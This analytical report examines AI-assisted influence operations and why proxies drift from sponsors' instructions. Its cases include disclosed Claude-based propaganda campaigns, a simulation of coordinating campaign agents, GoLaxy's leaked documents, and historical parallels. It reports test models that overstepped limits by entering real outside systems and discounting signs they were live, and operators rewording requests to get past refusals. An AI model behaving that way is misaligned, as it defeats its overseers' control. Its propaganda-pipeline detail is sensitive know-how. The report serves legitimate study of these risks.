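It also posed the greatest risk to outsiders. The network analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages from these conversations and built psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. Separately, it collected data from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. If those files leaked, the Iranian security services would have a list of people who discuss opposition politics.

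### A fake-news pipeline in Bangladesh

The Bangladeshi campaign had the least human involvement and the simplest setup. One person in Gaibandha District promoted the Awami League, the party that lost power in the 2024 uprising, and attacked its rivals with invented stories in Bengali. Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid for the work and no evidence of state direction, although some of the stories suited Indian interests.

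On each run, a custom program requested 15 headlines, 3 detailed false stories and 15 image-generator prompts from Claude. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, equivalent to about 100 runs. The output passed through cloud folders and became audio and video. A second script then queued the videos on YouTube on a schedule set a month ahead. The operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake" and wanted stories that were "hot and aggressive" and simple enough for villagers with limited literacy.

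This was barely an agent in the sense of a model that chooses its own steps. The program always made the same requests in the same order, and it received no information about viewers that could change the next batch. However, it let videos go out without a person publishing each one, which neither of the other campaigns clearly did. Anthropic could ban the operator's 29 Claude accounts, but any video already scheduled on YouTube would still go out unless the operator or YouTube cancelled it.

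### Ten campaign agents in a simulated network

In all three campaigns, people had arranged how the accounts would work together. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents could arrange this themselves in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*. The team, based mainly at the University of Southern California, built a small imitation of X with 50 agents, all running on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were campaign agents told to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles drawn from real Twitter users during the 2020 American election. Half of these users leaned towards the campaign's politics and half leaned against them.

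In each round, every agent saw up to 100 recommended posts, half from accounts it followed and half from random others, and could post, comment, re-share, follow or stay silent. A run lasted 50 rounds. The researchers compared three regimes and ran each one three times:

- **Common goal.** The campaign agents knew the objective but not who else was working towards it.
- **Teammate awareness.** They also had a list of their teammates' names.
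- **Collective decision-making.** They knew their teammates and, every five rounds, met in a private channel to review performance figures. Each agent proposed three recommendations, and a separate "orchestrator" agent merged these into a ranked list of five strategies for everyone to follow.

The researchers then measured how tightly the campaign agents worked together and how far their material travelled.

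| Measure | Common goal | Teammate awareness | Collective decision-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates' posts | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Density of links among campaign agents (1 = every possible link) | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Share of those links that ran both ways | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Similarity of their original posts (1 = identical) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
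| Overlap in the posts they re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Share of all original posts with the hashtag | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Re-shares by ordinary agents per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Average size of the cascade a campaign post set off | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.56 |

The main finding was that agents who knew who their teammates were coordinated nearly as much as agents who held strategy sessions. The agents' stated reasons suggest they did this by watching which of their teammates' posts did well and then copying or re-sharing them. One agent justified a re-share by saying that several teammates had already engaged with the post.

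The finding is solid for who interacted with whom, where the names alone produced the whole gain. It is weaker for the other measures, where deliberation also contributed. The names produced less than half of the total rise in re-share overlap and in use of the hashtag, and about three-fifths of the rise in re-shares by ordinary agents. None of the regimes widened the range of ordinary agents who engaged with the campaign, and there was about one comment for every three posts throughout.

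The word "emergent" is also questionable. Orlando and colleagues write that the agents coordinated without explicit guidelines, but their appendix describes the teammate prompt as adding "explicit instructions for coordination" to the shared goal. If so, the experiment cannot separate the effect of knowing the names from the effect of being told to cooperate. This matters a good deal to anyone asking whether agents would coordinate unprompted, but hardly matters to a sponsor, who can supply either the names or the instruction in a few lines of a standing file.

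The simulation's design limits how far the results apply to real platforms. Campaign agents made up a fifth of the population, a share no covert network has on X, and users could hardly miss them in feeds that drew on only 50 accounts. More than 80 per cent of the sympathetic agents who adopted the hashtag did so after seeing ten campaign posts or fewer. But the ordinary users were copies of the same model, so their quick uptake is not evidence that people would adopt the hashtag. Orlando and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation was small and used only one model and one hashtag, and that three repetitions were too few to test the network measures for statistical significance.

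*USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026), a university announcement, reports that the team later ran 500 agents with consistent results. This partly answers the objection about size, but the experiment still had no human readers. In the announcement, Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, rightly says that automated coordination is "already technically possible" and stresses that the study was only a simulation.

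### How much depends on the persona file

Olejnik's experiment with four small models better shows how standing instructions affect the writing itself. Olejnik defined each persona with a short template that fixed its ideology, style, tone and stance, and reused the template unchanged in every debate. How well a reply fitted its persona depended largely on the template's wording and little on the choice of model.

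A few adjectives that a sponsor writes once can shape thousands of replies that nobody reads in advance. The clearest example is a pair of far-right personas with the same ideology, whose files differed only in style, tone and stance. Depending on the model, 94 to 97 per cent of the aggressive and sarcastic persona's replies to counter-arguments were graded as extreme, compared with 37 to 67 per cent for the empathetic and analytical one.

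The models were much worse at keeping to a requested length. The requested length was about 300 characters, and only 3 to 25 per cent of direct replies came within a fifth of that, compared with 20 to 59 per cent of rebuttals. The target was approximate, but this is one of the few results that did not depend on an AI grader. The high marks for staying in character may somewhat overstate the models' performance.

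Olejnik also suggests that defenders might be able to spot automated accounts by their unnatural consistency. The personas kept the same stance and rhetoric almost everywhere, whereas real people change their tone with the subject and the company. The experiment did not test this on live accounts, and an operator who read the same result could write some inconsistency into the file.

### Swarms as a forecast

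*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) describes where these techniques might lead. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone, adapt in real time to people and platforms, need minimal human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

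None of the three campaigns that Anthropic disclosed clearly meets the whole definition. The MEK network had memory, operated on several platforms and held live conversations, but a committee oversaw it. The Bangladeshi pipeline needed little oversight but did not adapt.

The article is mostly a forecast. Its 22 authors call the harms they describe "conditional claims" and say that platform design, markets and politics will affect the outcome. Their documented examples fall short of a swarm: deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns of Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites with few human visitors, apparently so that web crawlers will feed them to AI models. Schroeder and colleagues project that one operator could run thousands of personas, test millions of small variations in wording and spread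 the most effective ones at machine speed. They add that groups of agents might develop their own norms and abandon the constraints their makers set.

Olejnik described an earlier version of the article as a conceptual model of the risk, without an architecture or measurements. That description is fair, and the article is not evidence that swarms exist. But the three campaigns and the simulation make parts of its forecast more plausible than they were when the first version appeared in June 2025.

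### What GoLaxy advertised

The boldest claim that a state-aligned swarm already works concerns GoLaxy, a data and AI company in Beijing. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, a colleague sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University a link to 399 pages of the company's internal documents in April 2025. Goldstein took them to Brett Benson, a political scientist who reads Chinese and was at first very sceptical. The two later put the collection online as *The GoLaxy Documents*. In an essay reprinted by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), they wrote that AI-driven propaganda was "operational, sophisticated" and no longer hypothetical, and that GoLaxy had already deployed its technology in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

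Reporters who reviewed the same documents for The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) were more careful. GoLaxy wrote that its Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro, could follow political events, pick targets in real time, create high-quality content and launch rapid counterattacks, which would be close to full automation. But the reporters could not tell from the documents whether GoLaxy had ever used GoPro to generate and distribute propaganda automatically.

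The work that the documents describe in detail is more ordinary. During China's Covid lockdowns, GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to amplify Elon Musk's praise of Chinese policy, apparently to little effect. While countering opposition to Hong Kong's 2020 security law, the company identified about 180,000 Twitter accounts and spread messages that played down the dissent. In December 2023, before Taiwan's election, it recommended messages that it "or others" could use to exploit divisions there. These recommendations were advice to a client, and people still chose whether and how to act on them.

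Another reason for caution is that most of the documents are undated, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023. A plan from 2020 cannot describe a system built on the language models of 2025. The Record reports that GoLaxy used the Chinese model DeepSeek for its personas, while The New York Times found that the company's website mentioned DeepSeek in connection with its public-facing platform, a different product from GoPro.

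Later readings of the documents have not closed this gap. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports on an analysis by Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, which found a system designed to watch politicians, track opinion during elections and run coordinated campaigns. The documents provide the strongest evidence about the system's design. They also contain profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress, but former American officials told The New York Times that they had seen no sign of a GoLaxy campaign in the United States.

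GoLaxy's relationship with the state is clearer than its technology, though still disputed. An institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010, and the documents describe work for China's main spy agency. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) places it among the for-profit firms that help the Communist Party shape opinion abroad. Defense One (2025) noted that nobody had publicly confirmed direct government control. The company calls itself independent and denies building a bot network or doing any work on Hong Kong or elections. After reporters contacted it, it began removing references to its national security work from its website. The removals make its denials less convincing but do not show that GoPro worked.

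### Whether any state has reached full automation

No disclosed state campaign reaches the third of Olejnik's levels, at which the system plans and adjusts the operation by itself. The Emirati campaign had a permanent mission, but a person still supplied the topics and managed each line of work. GoLaxy advertised something like the third level, but there is no public proof that it ran. The disclosed cases lack automated feedback. Even in the MEK network, which was more automated than the Emirati one, people updated the memory files.

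State-linked hackers have already used AI agents in feedback loops of this kind, though for espionage rather than influence operations. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. The human operator stepped in mainly to edit the agents' saved instructions. Public reporting links the group to the state hackers known as Midnight Blizzard.

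The most likely reason that influence operations lag behind is that their success is harder to measure. An agent can find out within minutes whether security software flags a file. Likes and views may come from bots, and even real ones are poor evidence that anyone changed their mind. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns but regards their effect on public opinion as an open question. An agent that optimised for engagement could run without people today, but it might drift far from what its sponsor wanted.

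All three standing-instruction campaigns became known because their operators used Claude. A state could have built a more automated system on an open-weight model, so the lack of a disclosed case is only weak evidence that no such system exists.

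## How agents come to act outside their instructions

Sponsors usually lose control of a message without anyone betraying them. In principal-agent theory, the sponsor is the principal and the proxy or AI system is the agent. According to the theory, the agent departs from its instructions because its aims differ from the principal's and the principal can easily check only a little of what the agent does.

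### Hidden information, hidden action and the cost of watching

A proxy knows its own competence, politics and other clients better than its sponsor does, a problem known as hidden information. A sponsor who cannot tell good proxies from bad ones will tend to offer a middling price, and the good ones may take better-paid work elsewhere. Once the work begins, the sponsor also faces hidden action, because it sees the results but not the proxy's conduct. If a campaign fails, the sponsor cannot tell whether the proxy was lazy or unlucky.

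This would not matter much if sponsors and proxies had the same aims. Sponsors try to align those aims through pay, but they can reward only what they can count, and a proxy paid per article will produce articles whether or not they serve the sponsor's purpose. Sponsors can also watch proxies more closely, but this takes money and time. A sensible sponsor stops adding supervisors once the next one would cost more than the damage that person would prevent, so even in a well-run operation proxies will sometimes depart from the sponsor's aims. Secrecy makes the problem worse because a government cannot easily sue over a secret contract, and each added supervisor is another person who could expose the operation.

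### Radio Free Europe and Hungary in 1956

Radio Free Europe (RFE) was an American station in Munich that broadcast to Eastern Europe in its listeners' languages. The CIA secretly funded it, the Free Europe Committee in New York oversaw it, and exiles wrote most of the political commentary. On 23 October 1956 a student demonstration in Budapest turned into an armed revolt against communist rule. On 4 November Soviet forces launched the attack that crushed the revolt.

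American managers directed the exiles through written policy statements called guidances, which left individual programmes to the broadcasters. In one from March 1956, quoted in A. Ross Johnson's *Setting the Record Straight* (2006), they saw "no likelihood of military action by the West". On 28 October the New York office instructed the station not to support any individual politician in Hungary's temporary government, especially communists such as the new prime minister, Imre Nagy. The next day a committee of officials in Washington cautioned against giving the rebels tactical advice.

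The Hungarian Service did not keep to this line. Many of its commentaries condemned Nagy, sometimes in abusive terms. On 30 October it broadcast military advice, including a freelance contributor's account of how to make a petrol bomb. On the day of the Soviet attack, editor Zoltan Thury reviewed a British newspaper article predicting that pressure on Washington to send military help would become inevitable. Thury added that "a practical manifestation of Western sympathy is expected at any hour".

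In December William Griffith, the station's policy adviser in Munich, graded 308 scripts from the month after the revolt began, about 70 per cent of the output other than news. He gave 78 an A, 93 a B, 81 a C, 37 a D and 19 an F, so more than half were good and 18 per cent were poor or worse. Only 12 of the 26 main broadcasters averaged an A or a B, and three senior editors, who should have been correcting everyone else, averaged a D.

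Griffith found few real breaches of policy and complained mostly about tone. Johnson counts four clear breaches (three programmes that gave tactical advice, and Thury's review) and faults Griffith for leaving out the attacks on Nagy. Both had a stake in the findings. Griffith was assessing programmes that his own office was supposed to guide, and Johnson openly acknowledges having spent nearly half a career with RFE and its sister station. But Johnson's count is harsher than Griffith's, so it is hard to dismiss as a defence of an old employer.

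The Hungarian Service had most of the conditions for drift at once. Its staff were to the right of opinion inside Hungary, and the outbreak of fighting overwhelmed them. Their director was ill. Only one of the American managers spoke Hungarian, nobody outside the service approved scripts before they aired, and some of the translators were busy with the rebels' radio stations. The New York office did not raise the service's attacks on Nagy with Munich until 2 November, after New York's review staff had summarised some of them and a Yugoslav official had complained to an American diplomat. On 3 November, a day before the tanks moved in, New York ordered that scripts be checked before broadcast.

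The service put out just over 500 programmes in the critical month, or around 17 a day, few enough for a handful of Hungarian speakers to have reviewed. RFE's Polish Service worked under the same management and the same rule against prior approval, yet an internal review of its scripts that autumn praised its discipline. Johnson points out that many of its staff had been through the Warsaw Uprising and were more in tune with opinion at home. Their task was also easier because Poland avoided a war. Even so, the comparison suggests that who the broadcasters were mattered at least as much as how closely managers supervised them.

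### How much the broadcasts mattered

Historians disagree about whether Radio Free Europe (RFE) promised military help. *Review of Radio Free Europe Hungarian Broadcasts* (Meyer, 1956) assured the CIA's director that it had not, but Meyer was a CIA official writing about a CIA operation. *Radio Free Europe in 1956, as Hungarian Refugees Remembered* (Mink, 2024) holds that no programme even suggested American or UN troops would come. The National Security Archive holds that some broadcasts did encourage the rebels to believe Western support was imminent. Thury's review, an RFE programme, shows that Mink's claim is too strong, although Johnson could find no other programme like it in the various reviews of the broadcasts.

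Even so, when RFE commissioned a survey of 1,000 Hungarian refugees in Austria, half the respondents thought American broadcasts had given the impression that the United States was willing to fight for Hungary. Some may have confused American stations with Radio Madrid, which was telling Hungarians that Western volunteers were massing on the border. Johnson's main explanation is that RFE's accurate reports on rallies, speeches and Red Cross parcels, all within policy, raised hopes more than the few bad programmes did. If Johnson is right, the harm would have been only partly prevented if RFE's Munich staff had followed policy perfectly.

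There is a separate dispute over whether the broadcasts contributed to the Soviet decision to invade. Granville (2004), in *Radio Free Europe's Impact on the Kremlin in the Hungarian Crisis*, argues that they probably did. In Granville's account, they weakened Moscow's faith in Nagy's ability to keep order and raised early fears that Hungary would leave the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance. They also helped bring about the disbanding of Hungary's security police, which left a gap for Soviet troops to fill. Granville concedes that nobody has found conclusive proof. Johnson replies that Soviet leaders had diplomats, KGB officers and generals reporting from Hungary and did not need a radio station to learn what was happening.

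Johnson's argument is stronger, because Granville's rests largely on the order of events. But the influence Granville describes would have been indirect. Broadcasts would have stirred up crowds, and Soviet officials would then have reported on the crowds. The surviving notes of the Kremlin's meetings are fragmentary and could easily contain no trace of this influence.

### Prigozhin's network and its two masters

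The Hungarian broadcasters got carried away for a few weeks, whereas Yevgeny Prigozhin's organisation served the Russian state for about a decade before he turned on the country's military leadership. Prigozhin, who owned a catering company, ran the Wagner mercenary group and financed the Internet Research Agency, the "troll farm" that interfered in the 2016 American election. Bellingcat's *Putin Chef's Kisses of Death* (2020) analysed eight months of his telephone records from 2013 and 2014 and found that his calls to senior people in the Kremlin and the defence ministry were too intense to be explained by his catering business.

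Prigozhin led an armed mutiny in June 2023. His network included Cyber Front Z, a Telegram channel and nominally independent group in St Petersburg that coordinated support for the invasion of Ukraine. *Life After Death?* (Wahlstrom, Mainor and Kapellmann Zafra, 2024) found that the channel kept promoting Prigozhin and Wagner throughout the mutiny and afterwards. During the mutiny, an outlet built to support Russia's war was therefore backing a rebellion against the people running the war.

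This is an example of hidden information. As long as Prigozhin and the Kremlin wanted the same things, Cyber Front Z's posts looked the same whether its staff were loyal to the state or to Prigozhin, who had appointed their head, so nobody could have determined their loyalty by reading the posts.

The Russian state then dismantled Prigozhin's network unevenly. His overt media company, Patriot Group, closed quickly, and the troll farm reportedly closed too. A covert campaign aimed at right-wing Americans continued at about the same level. Meanwhile, a political marketing consultancy in Togo with alleged financial ties to Prigozhin became more active. Wahlstrom and colleagues suggest that the consultancy was beyond the Russian government's reach and may also have been pursuing local projects of its own, though they could not confirm this.

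Other parts went to the foreign intelligence service, the SVR. *Sixty Russian agents identified* (Layan, Peruchon and Álvarez Jurado, 2026) is based on 1,431 pages of leaked internal documents and a separate record of preparations for a meeting in December 2023. The SVR used the meeting to set up a secret channel for funding Politology, the organisation behind the operation in Bangui. The SVR's questions, as the reporters quote them, were about which bank would receive the money and how to make the spending look normal to Russian regulators. Within days, two companies had signed the contract through which the funds would be paid. Politology spent more than $7.3 million between January and September 2024.

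Layan and colleagues say the SVR now controls the network, and name a general who sets its main priorities. *Anatomy of deception* (2026), by All Eyes on Wagner, a partner in the same investigation, says more cautiously that Politology began to work "in concert with the SVR". The difference matters for drift because an organisation that works with the SVR, rather than under it, can keep its own aims. The network's funding supports the claim that the SVR controls it, but at least 17 of the roughly 60 agents the reporters identified had worked for Prigozhin, so many of the staff stayed on after the state changed who paid them.

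A proxy may also act outside its instructions because it is working for another sponsor. In 2024 two of Politology's men, Maxim Shugaley and Samer Sueifa, were officially helping Chad's transitional president, Mahamat Déby, to win an election. The leaked documents suggest that they were really there to set Déby against his prime minister, Succès Masra, so that both would lose control and Chad would move closer to Russia. If so, they were obeying Moscow while acting outside the instructions of Déby, who had them at his campaign headquarters.

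### What changes when the agent is a machine

Money and ideology explain much of this history, but these motives mostly do not carry over to AI agents. A language model earns no fee and has no business to protect. It has not lost a country to the Soviet army, and it will not lead an armed revolt against its sponsor. Operators can also record everything it writes, which Griffith's colleagues could not do with their staff, so the conduct of a well-logged agent is more likely to go unread than to be hidden.

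Replacing human proxies with AI agents removes most, but not all, of the zeal and self-interest that can lead proxies to exceed their instructions. Models have leanings from their training, and some shift under pressure in ways that look like zeal. Olejnik's far-left and far-right personas, for example, became more extreme when another speaker challenged them. AI also replaces only some of the human proxies. A contractor who runs a model for a ministry still has invoices to justify, and an exile who writes its standing instructions still has a cause to advance.

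A sponsor that replaces human employees with AI agents still faces a problem of hidden information, though in a different form. It can read what a model has written but cannot reliably tell how the model will handle a situation that the instructions do not mention. With a human employee, the sponsor could at least ask about past jobs or notice strong political views, such as a hatred of Imre Nagy.

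### Instructions taken at their word

Written instructions are always incomplete. People fill the gaps with what they know about their employer, but even they can get this badly wrong. For example, guidance issued on 28 October 1956 directed Radio Free Europe to avoid supporting Nagy. It implied that the station should not attack him either, but Johnson admits that this could have been clearer. A commentator who called Nagy a traitor violated the intent of the guidance, though arguably not its wording.

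An AI agent has only its instruction file, its training and whatever it can look up. Suppose a sponsor writes "answer every critic of the minister". A sensible press officer would leave a dead soldier's mother alone, but an agent might follow the instruction and reply to her within seconds. Or suppose the file forbids any mention of the sponsoring country. If a stranger asks the persona directly about that country, its silence could reveal more than an answer would. Modern models infer much of what their users mean, so such errors may be uncommon. They are still hard to predict, because the sponsor learns that a rule was missing only when the agent meets a situation that required it.

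Cybersecurity testing provides the clearest recent evidence that agents can exceed their scope. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into real outside systems during four tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the first three incidents affected three organisations and involved three different models, each attempting a routine hacking exercise. In its September assessment Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned. The models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued the task recklessly, though they had not tried to hide what they were doing.

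The people who set up the tests are partly to blame, since they gave the models false information about where they were. The models also lacked the cyber safeguards that released versions have, which is standard in such tests. But the false information doesn't fully explain the models' behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions.

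Such incidents seem to be rare. Anthropic initially found three in more than 141,000 test runs, and a later, larger search found no cases of similar severity beyond the four. These counts are weak evidence of how often a connected agent would overstep, because the agents were connected by accident. None of the tests involved propaganda, but the pattern of reasoning may carry over to influence operations, with an agent explaining away evidence that it has exceeded its permitted limits because it has a task to finish. An agent that runs personas could do this when a public argument turns into a private conversation with a vulnerable person.

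### Optimising for engagement

An agent told to win attention may win more of it but change the sponsor's message. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote competing social media posts from the same news article and competing election statements from the same candidate's biography. GPT-4o mini, playing 20 different people, chose between the messages and explained its choices. The researchers then trained each model on its winning messages. In a second version of the training, the models also learned to predict the simulated audience's comments.

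The instructions told the models to stay truthful. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages against the sources, and human evaluators validated its judgements. The figures below are the percentages of messages it flagged.

| Type of harmful content | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation, social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
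| Disinformation, social media | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour, social media | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour, social media | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation, elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| Disinformation, elections | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populist rhetoric, elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| Populist rhetoric, elections | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |

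The most quoted figure is a 188.6 per cent increase in social media disinformation, alongside a 7.5-point gain in how often the trained model beat the untrained one. This figure is for Qwen, whose disinformation rate rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent. Llama's rate fell by 14.7 per cent with one training method and 28.9 per cent with the other. El and Zou report an average rise of 71.1 per cent, but they averaged the percentage changes, which gives great weight to Qwen's low starting point. Averaging the rates themselves gives a much smaller increase, from about 4.7 to 5.2 per cent.

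The election results are less dramatic but more convincing. Disinformation rose by 22 to 27 per cent in both models with both methods, and populist rhetoric rose in every case. Across all three settings, including sales pitches, harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. The abstract is written slightly carelessly, pairing Llama's 4.9-point gain in vote share with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism, but the changes go in the same direction for both models.

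The falsehoods could be small. One source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, and a trained model's post gave the number as 80. Such an error would hardly matter to a sponsor of crude propaganda, but it would matter to one running a fake research institute, because the institute's value depends on a reputation for accuracy. A sponsor who had asked for a measured tone would also care if the model produced populism.

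It is uncertain how much of this would happen in a live campaign, because the audience in the experiment was another language model. El and Zou also tested human readers, who preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons, but these readers compared only sales pitches and judged only which was more appealing. The experiment also changed the models through training, whereas an agent that only kept notes on which posts did well might adapt more weakly. No disclosed influence campaign has an automated feedback loop of either kind, so for now this cause of drift is a well-founded expectation. People who watch a dashboard and rewrite the instructions every evening could produce the same drift by hand.

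### An agent with a second set of rules

A sponsor who uses a commercial model relies on an agent that already answers to its provider. The provider has trained the model to follow certain rules whatever the sponsor's standing instructions say, and the sponsor cannot negotiate with the provider. Economists call an arrangement with one agent and several principals common agency. A commercial model has two principals by design, whereas Prigozhin's staff had two in practice.

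Refusal is therefore a form of drift from the sponsor's point of view, even when everyone else should welcome it. Besides its refusal in Bangui, Claude refused or partly refused several requests from the Turkish firm building an election-manipulation platform for Malaysia. Anthropic reports that Claude identified one fabricated dossier as material for political defamation and objected to language that openly evoked a psychological operation. The operator softened the wording and kept building towards the same capability.

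An operator at a keyboard notices an outright refusal at once, whereas RFE's managers needed days to discover what their commentators were saying. Partial compliance is harder to spot. A model may leave out the worst accusation or mark a claim as unverified, as Claude did for a user in Russian state media, and a busy operator may not see the change. In an automated pipeline with no operator watching, a script that publishes whatever the model returns could publish a refusal under the name of a supposed local journalist.

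The provider can also change its rules or replace the model without consulting the sponsor, so instructions that once worked may stop working. Operators can avoid most of this by running an open-weight model, and the ones Olejnik tested never refused. But they then lose a check that sometimes protects the sponsor too, since a model's refusal to help with a defamatory dossier may prevent a scandal for its user.

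Human proxies also refuse, and they can do more damage than a model that refuses because they can go to the press themselves. Ephrem Yalike, a Central African journalist, worked for Russian agents for two and a half years and then told reporters about it. Layan and colleagues drew on his account when they examined the leaked files. If a model refuses, its provider may go to the press.

### Small error rates at large volume

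Even an agent that almost always follows its instructions will produce a steady supply of unauthorised material if it writes enough. Suppose a campaign publishes N items a day, a fraction r of them breach the instructions, and people review a fraction q before publication and catch every breach they see. Then:

Unauthorised items per day = N × r × (1 − q)

The numbers below are invented to show how the formula behaves, with one item in 1,000 going wrong.

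| Items per day (N) | Share reviewed (q) | Unauthorised items per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | 1 |
| 200,000 | None | 200 |
| 200,000 | 90% | 20 |
| 200,000 | 99.5% | 1 |

To get back to one missed breach a day after the expansion, the sponsor would have to review 199,000 items a day. At 30 seconds per item, one person could review 960 in an eight-hour day, so the job would take about 207 people. Hiring that many would remove much of the reason for using AI. This calculation also assumes, optimistically, that reviewers miss nothing. If they catch nine breaches in ten, 20 a day get through even when they read everything.

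No disclosed campaign comes near 200,000 items a day, and nobody has published a reliable value of r for one. RFE's Hungarian Service offers a rough human comparison. It had four clear breaches in just over 500 programmes, or slightly under 1 in 125, not counting the attacks on Nagy. That rate is several times higher than the invented one, but it produced only four breaches because RFE broadcast so little.

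The formula counts every breach equally, which is its main weakness. Most unauthorised posts would go unnoticed, as most authorised ones do, but one might accuse the wrong general of treason. Thury's press review was one item among hundreds, and writers on the Cold War were still citing it half a century later.

### When every agent makes the same mistake

The formula gives an average, which can mislead if errors occur together. With 200,000 items a day and independent errors at a rate of 1 in 1,000, the daily number of errors would nearly always fall between about 170 and 230. Suppose instead that the errors come from one bad line in a file that every agent reads, and that the line only matters when a particular subject is in the news, which happens one day in 1,000. The average is still 200 errors a day, but the agents would make no errors for years and then get all 200,000 items wrong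 in a single day.

Agents in a real campaign would make some mistakes independently and others in common. Shared standing instructions make common mistakes more likely, because each agent resolves the same ambiguity in much the same way. Agents that run on the same model also share its blind spots, even if each persona has a different name and tone. Shared memory can spread mistakes too. A factual error in the doctrine that the MEK network kept in memory would have reached everyone who built on it. In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, agents copied whatever had worked for their teammates, which would spread a popular mistake even if it began with one agent.

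The errors by RFE's staff were more scattered. Some of its Hungarian broadcasters wrote good scripts in the same week that others wrote terrible ones, and the Polish desk was unaffected. These differences made the staff hard to manage but also limited the damage.

Identical errors are easier to find if someone checks before publication. A reader who sampled 100 of the 200,000 items on the bad morning would see the fault 100 times, whereas the same sample would usually miss independent errors. But a reviewer who works from the same flawed file may not recognise the fault. Correction is also faster. RFE took until early 1957 to replace the Hungarian Service's leadership and dismiss 13 people, while an operator can change one line and every later session will start from the new version. However, notes that the agents saved under the old line will stay in their memory unless someone removes them.

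## False reports of success and what campaigns achieve

A sponsor can correct a campaign only after learning that something has gone wrong, and most of its information comes from the people it pays, who usually want the budget renewed. In other contracted work the client can inspect the result, but to find out whether a campaign changed minds abroad, a government would have to compare people who saw it with similar people who did not, while news, rival campaigns and real events were also changing opinion.

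Small effects also need very large surveys. Suppose a share p of the public supports a policy and a campaign shifts that share by d. By the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of catching a real effect), the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 15.7 × p(1 − p) / d²

If opinion is evenly split, detecting a shift of 1 percentage point requires surveying about 39,000 people who saw the campaign and as many who did not. Detecting a shift of 21 points would require only about 90 in each group. Few sponsors can run the larger survey in a foreign country without drawing attention, so their proxies report what they can count, such as posts, views, clicks and press mentions.

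### The Social Design Agency's files

The fullest record of such reporting comes from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm that works for Russia's Presidential Administration. Since 2022 it has run a campaign called Doppelgänger, which publishes false articles on copies of real news websites. In 2024 an anonymous source gave thousands of the firm's files to the newspapers Delfi Estonia and Süddeutsche Zeitung.

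CEPA, an American think tank, wrote that the agency had fabricated 33.9 million social media comments in the first four months of 2024. That figure measures output and would be the same if nobody had read the comments.

The firm's advertising records are more useful. *Influence by Design* (Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova, 2025) examines 480 screenshots from the software that Facebook advertisers use to manage their campaigns. Between May and July 2022, the firm's advertisements appeared on screens at least 15.2 million times and brought at least 74,000 clicks to propaganda websites, for about $48,000. Roughly one appearance in 200 led to a click. A manager could truthfully report either the appearances or the clicks, but neither number shows that anyone read the articles, let alone believed them.

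An undated note in the files goes further and tries to measure the agency's share of all disinformation in four countries. It starts from Meta's count of more than 40 million misleading posts across Europe in the first half of 2023, including 7.4 million in France and 6.8 million in Germany. Because Meta had not said whose posts these were, the note takes one fact-checking organisation in each country and calculates what percentage of its posts from January to September 2023 dealt with the agency's material. It concludes that the project was succeeding in France and Germany and recommends expanding it to Italy and Spain.

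This method is badly flawed because fact-checkers' posts are a poor sample of what is circulating. Fact-checkers choose which falsehoods to investigate, and a forged copy of a famous newspaper is an obvious choice. The method also seems unable to produce an unfavorable result, since frequent debunking counted as success and less debunking in a country counted as room to expand there.

Minutes from September 2023 record that the agency's monitoring team was also gathering foreign press mentions of Doppelgänger for a report to showcase the agency's work. Bouchaud and colleagues think the team had a second aim, to learn what investigators had discovered. This is plausible, since the agency did change its tactics.

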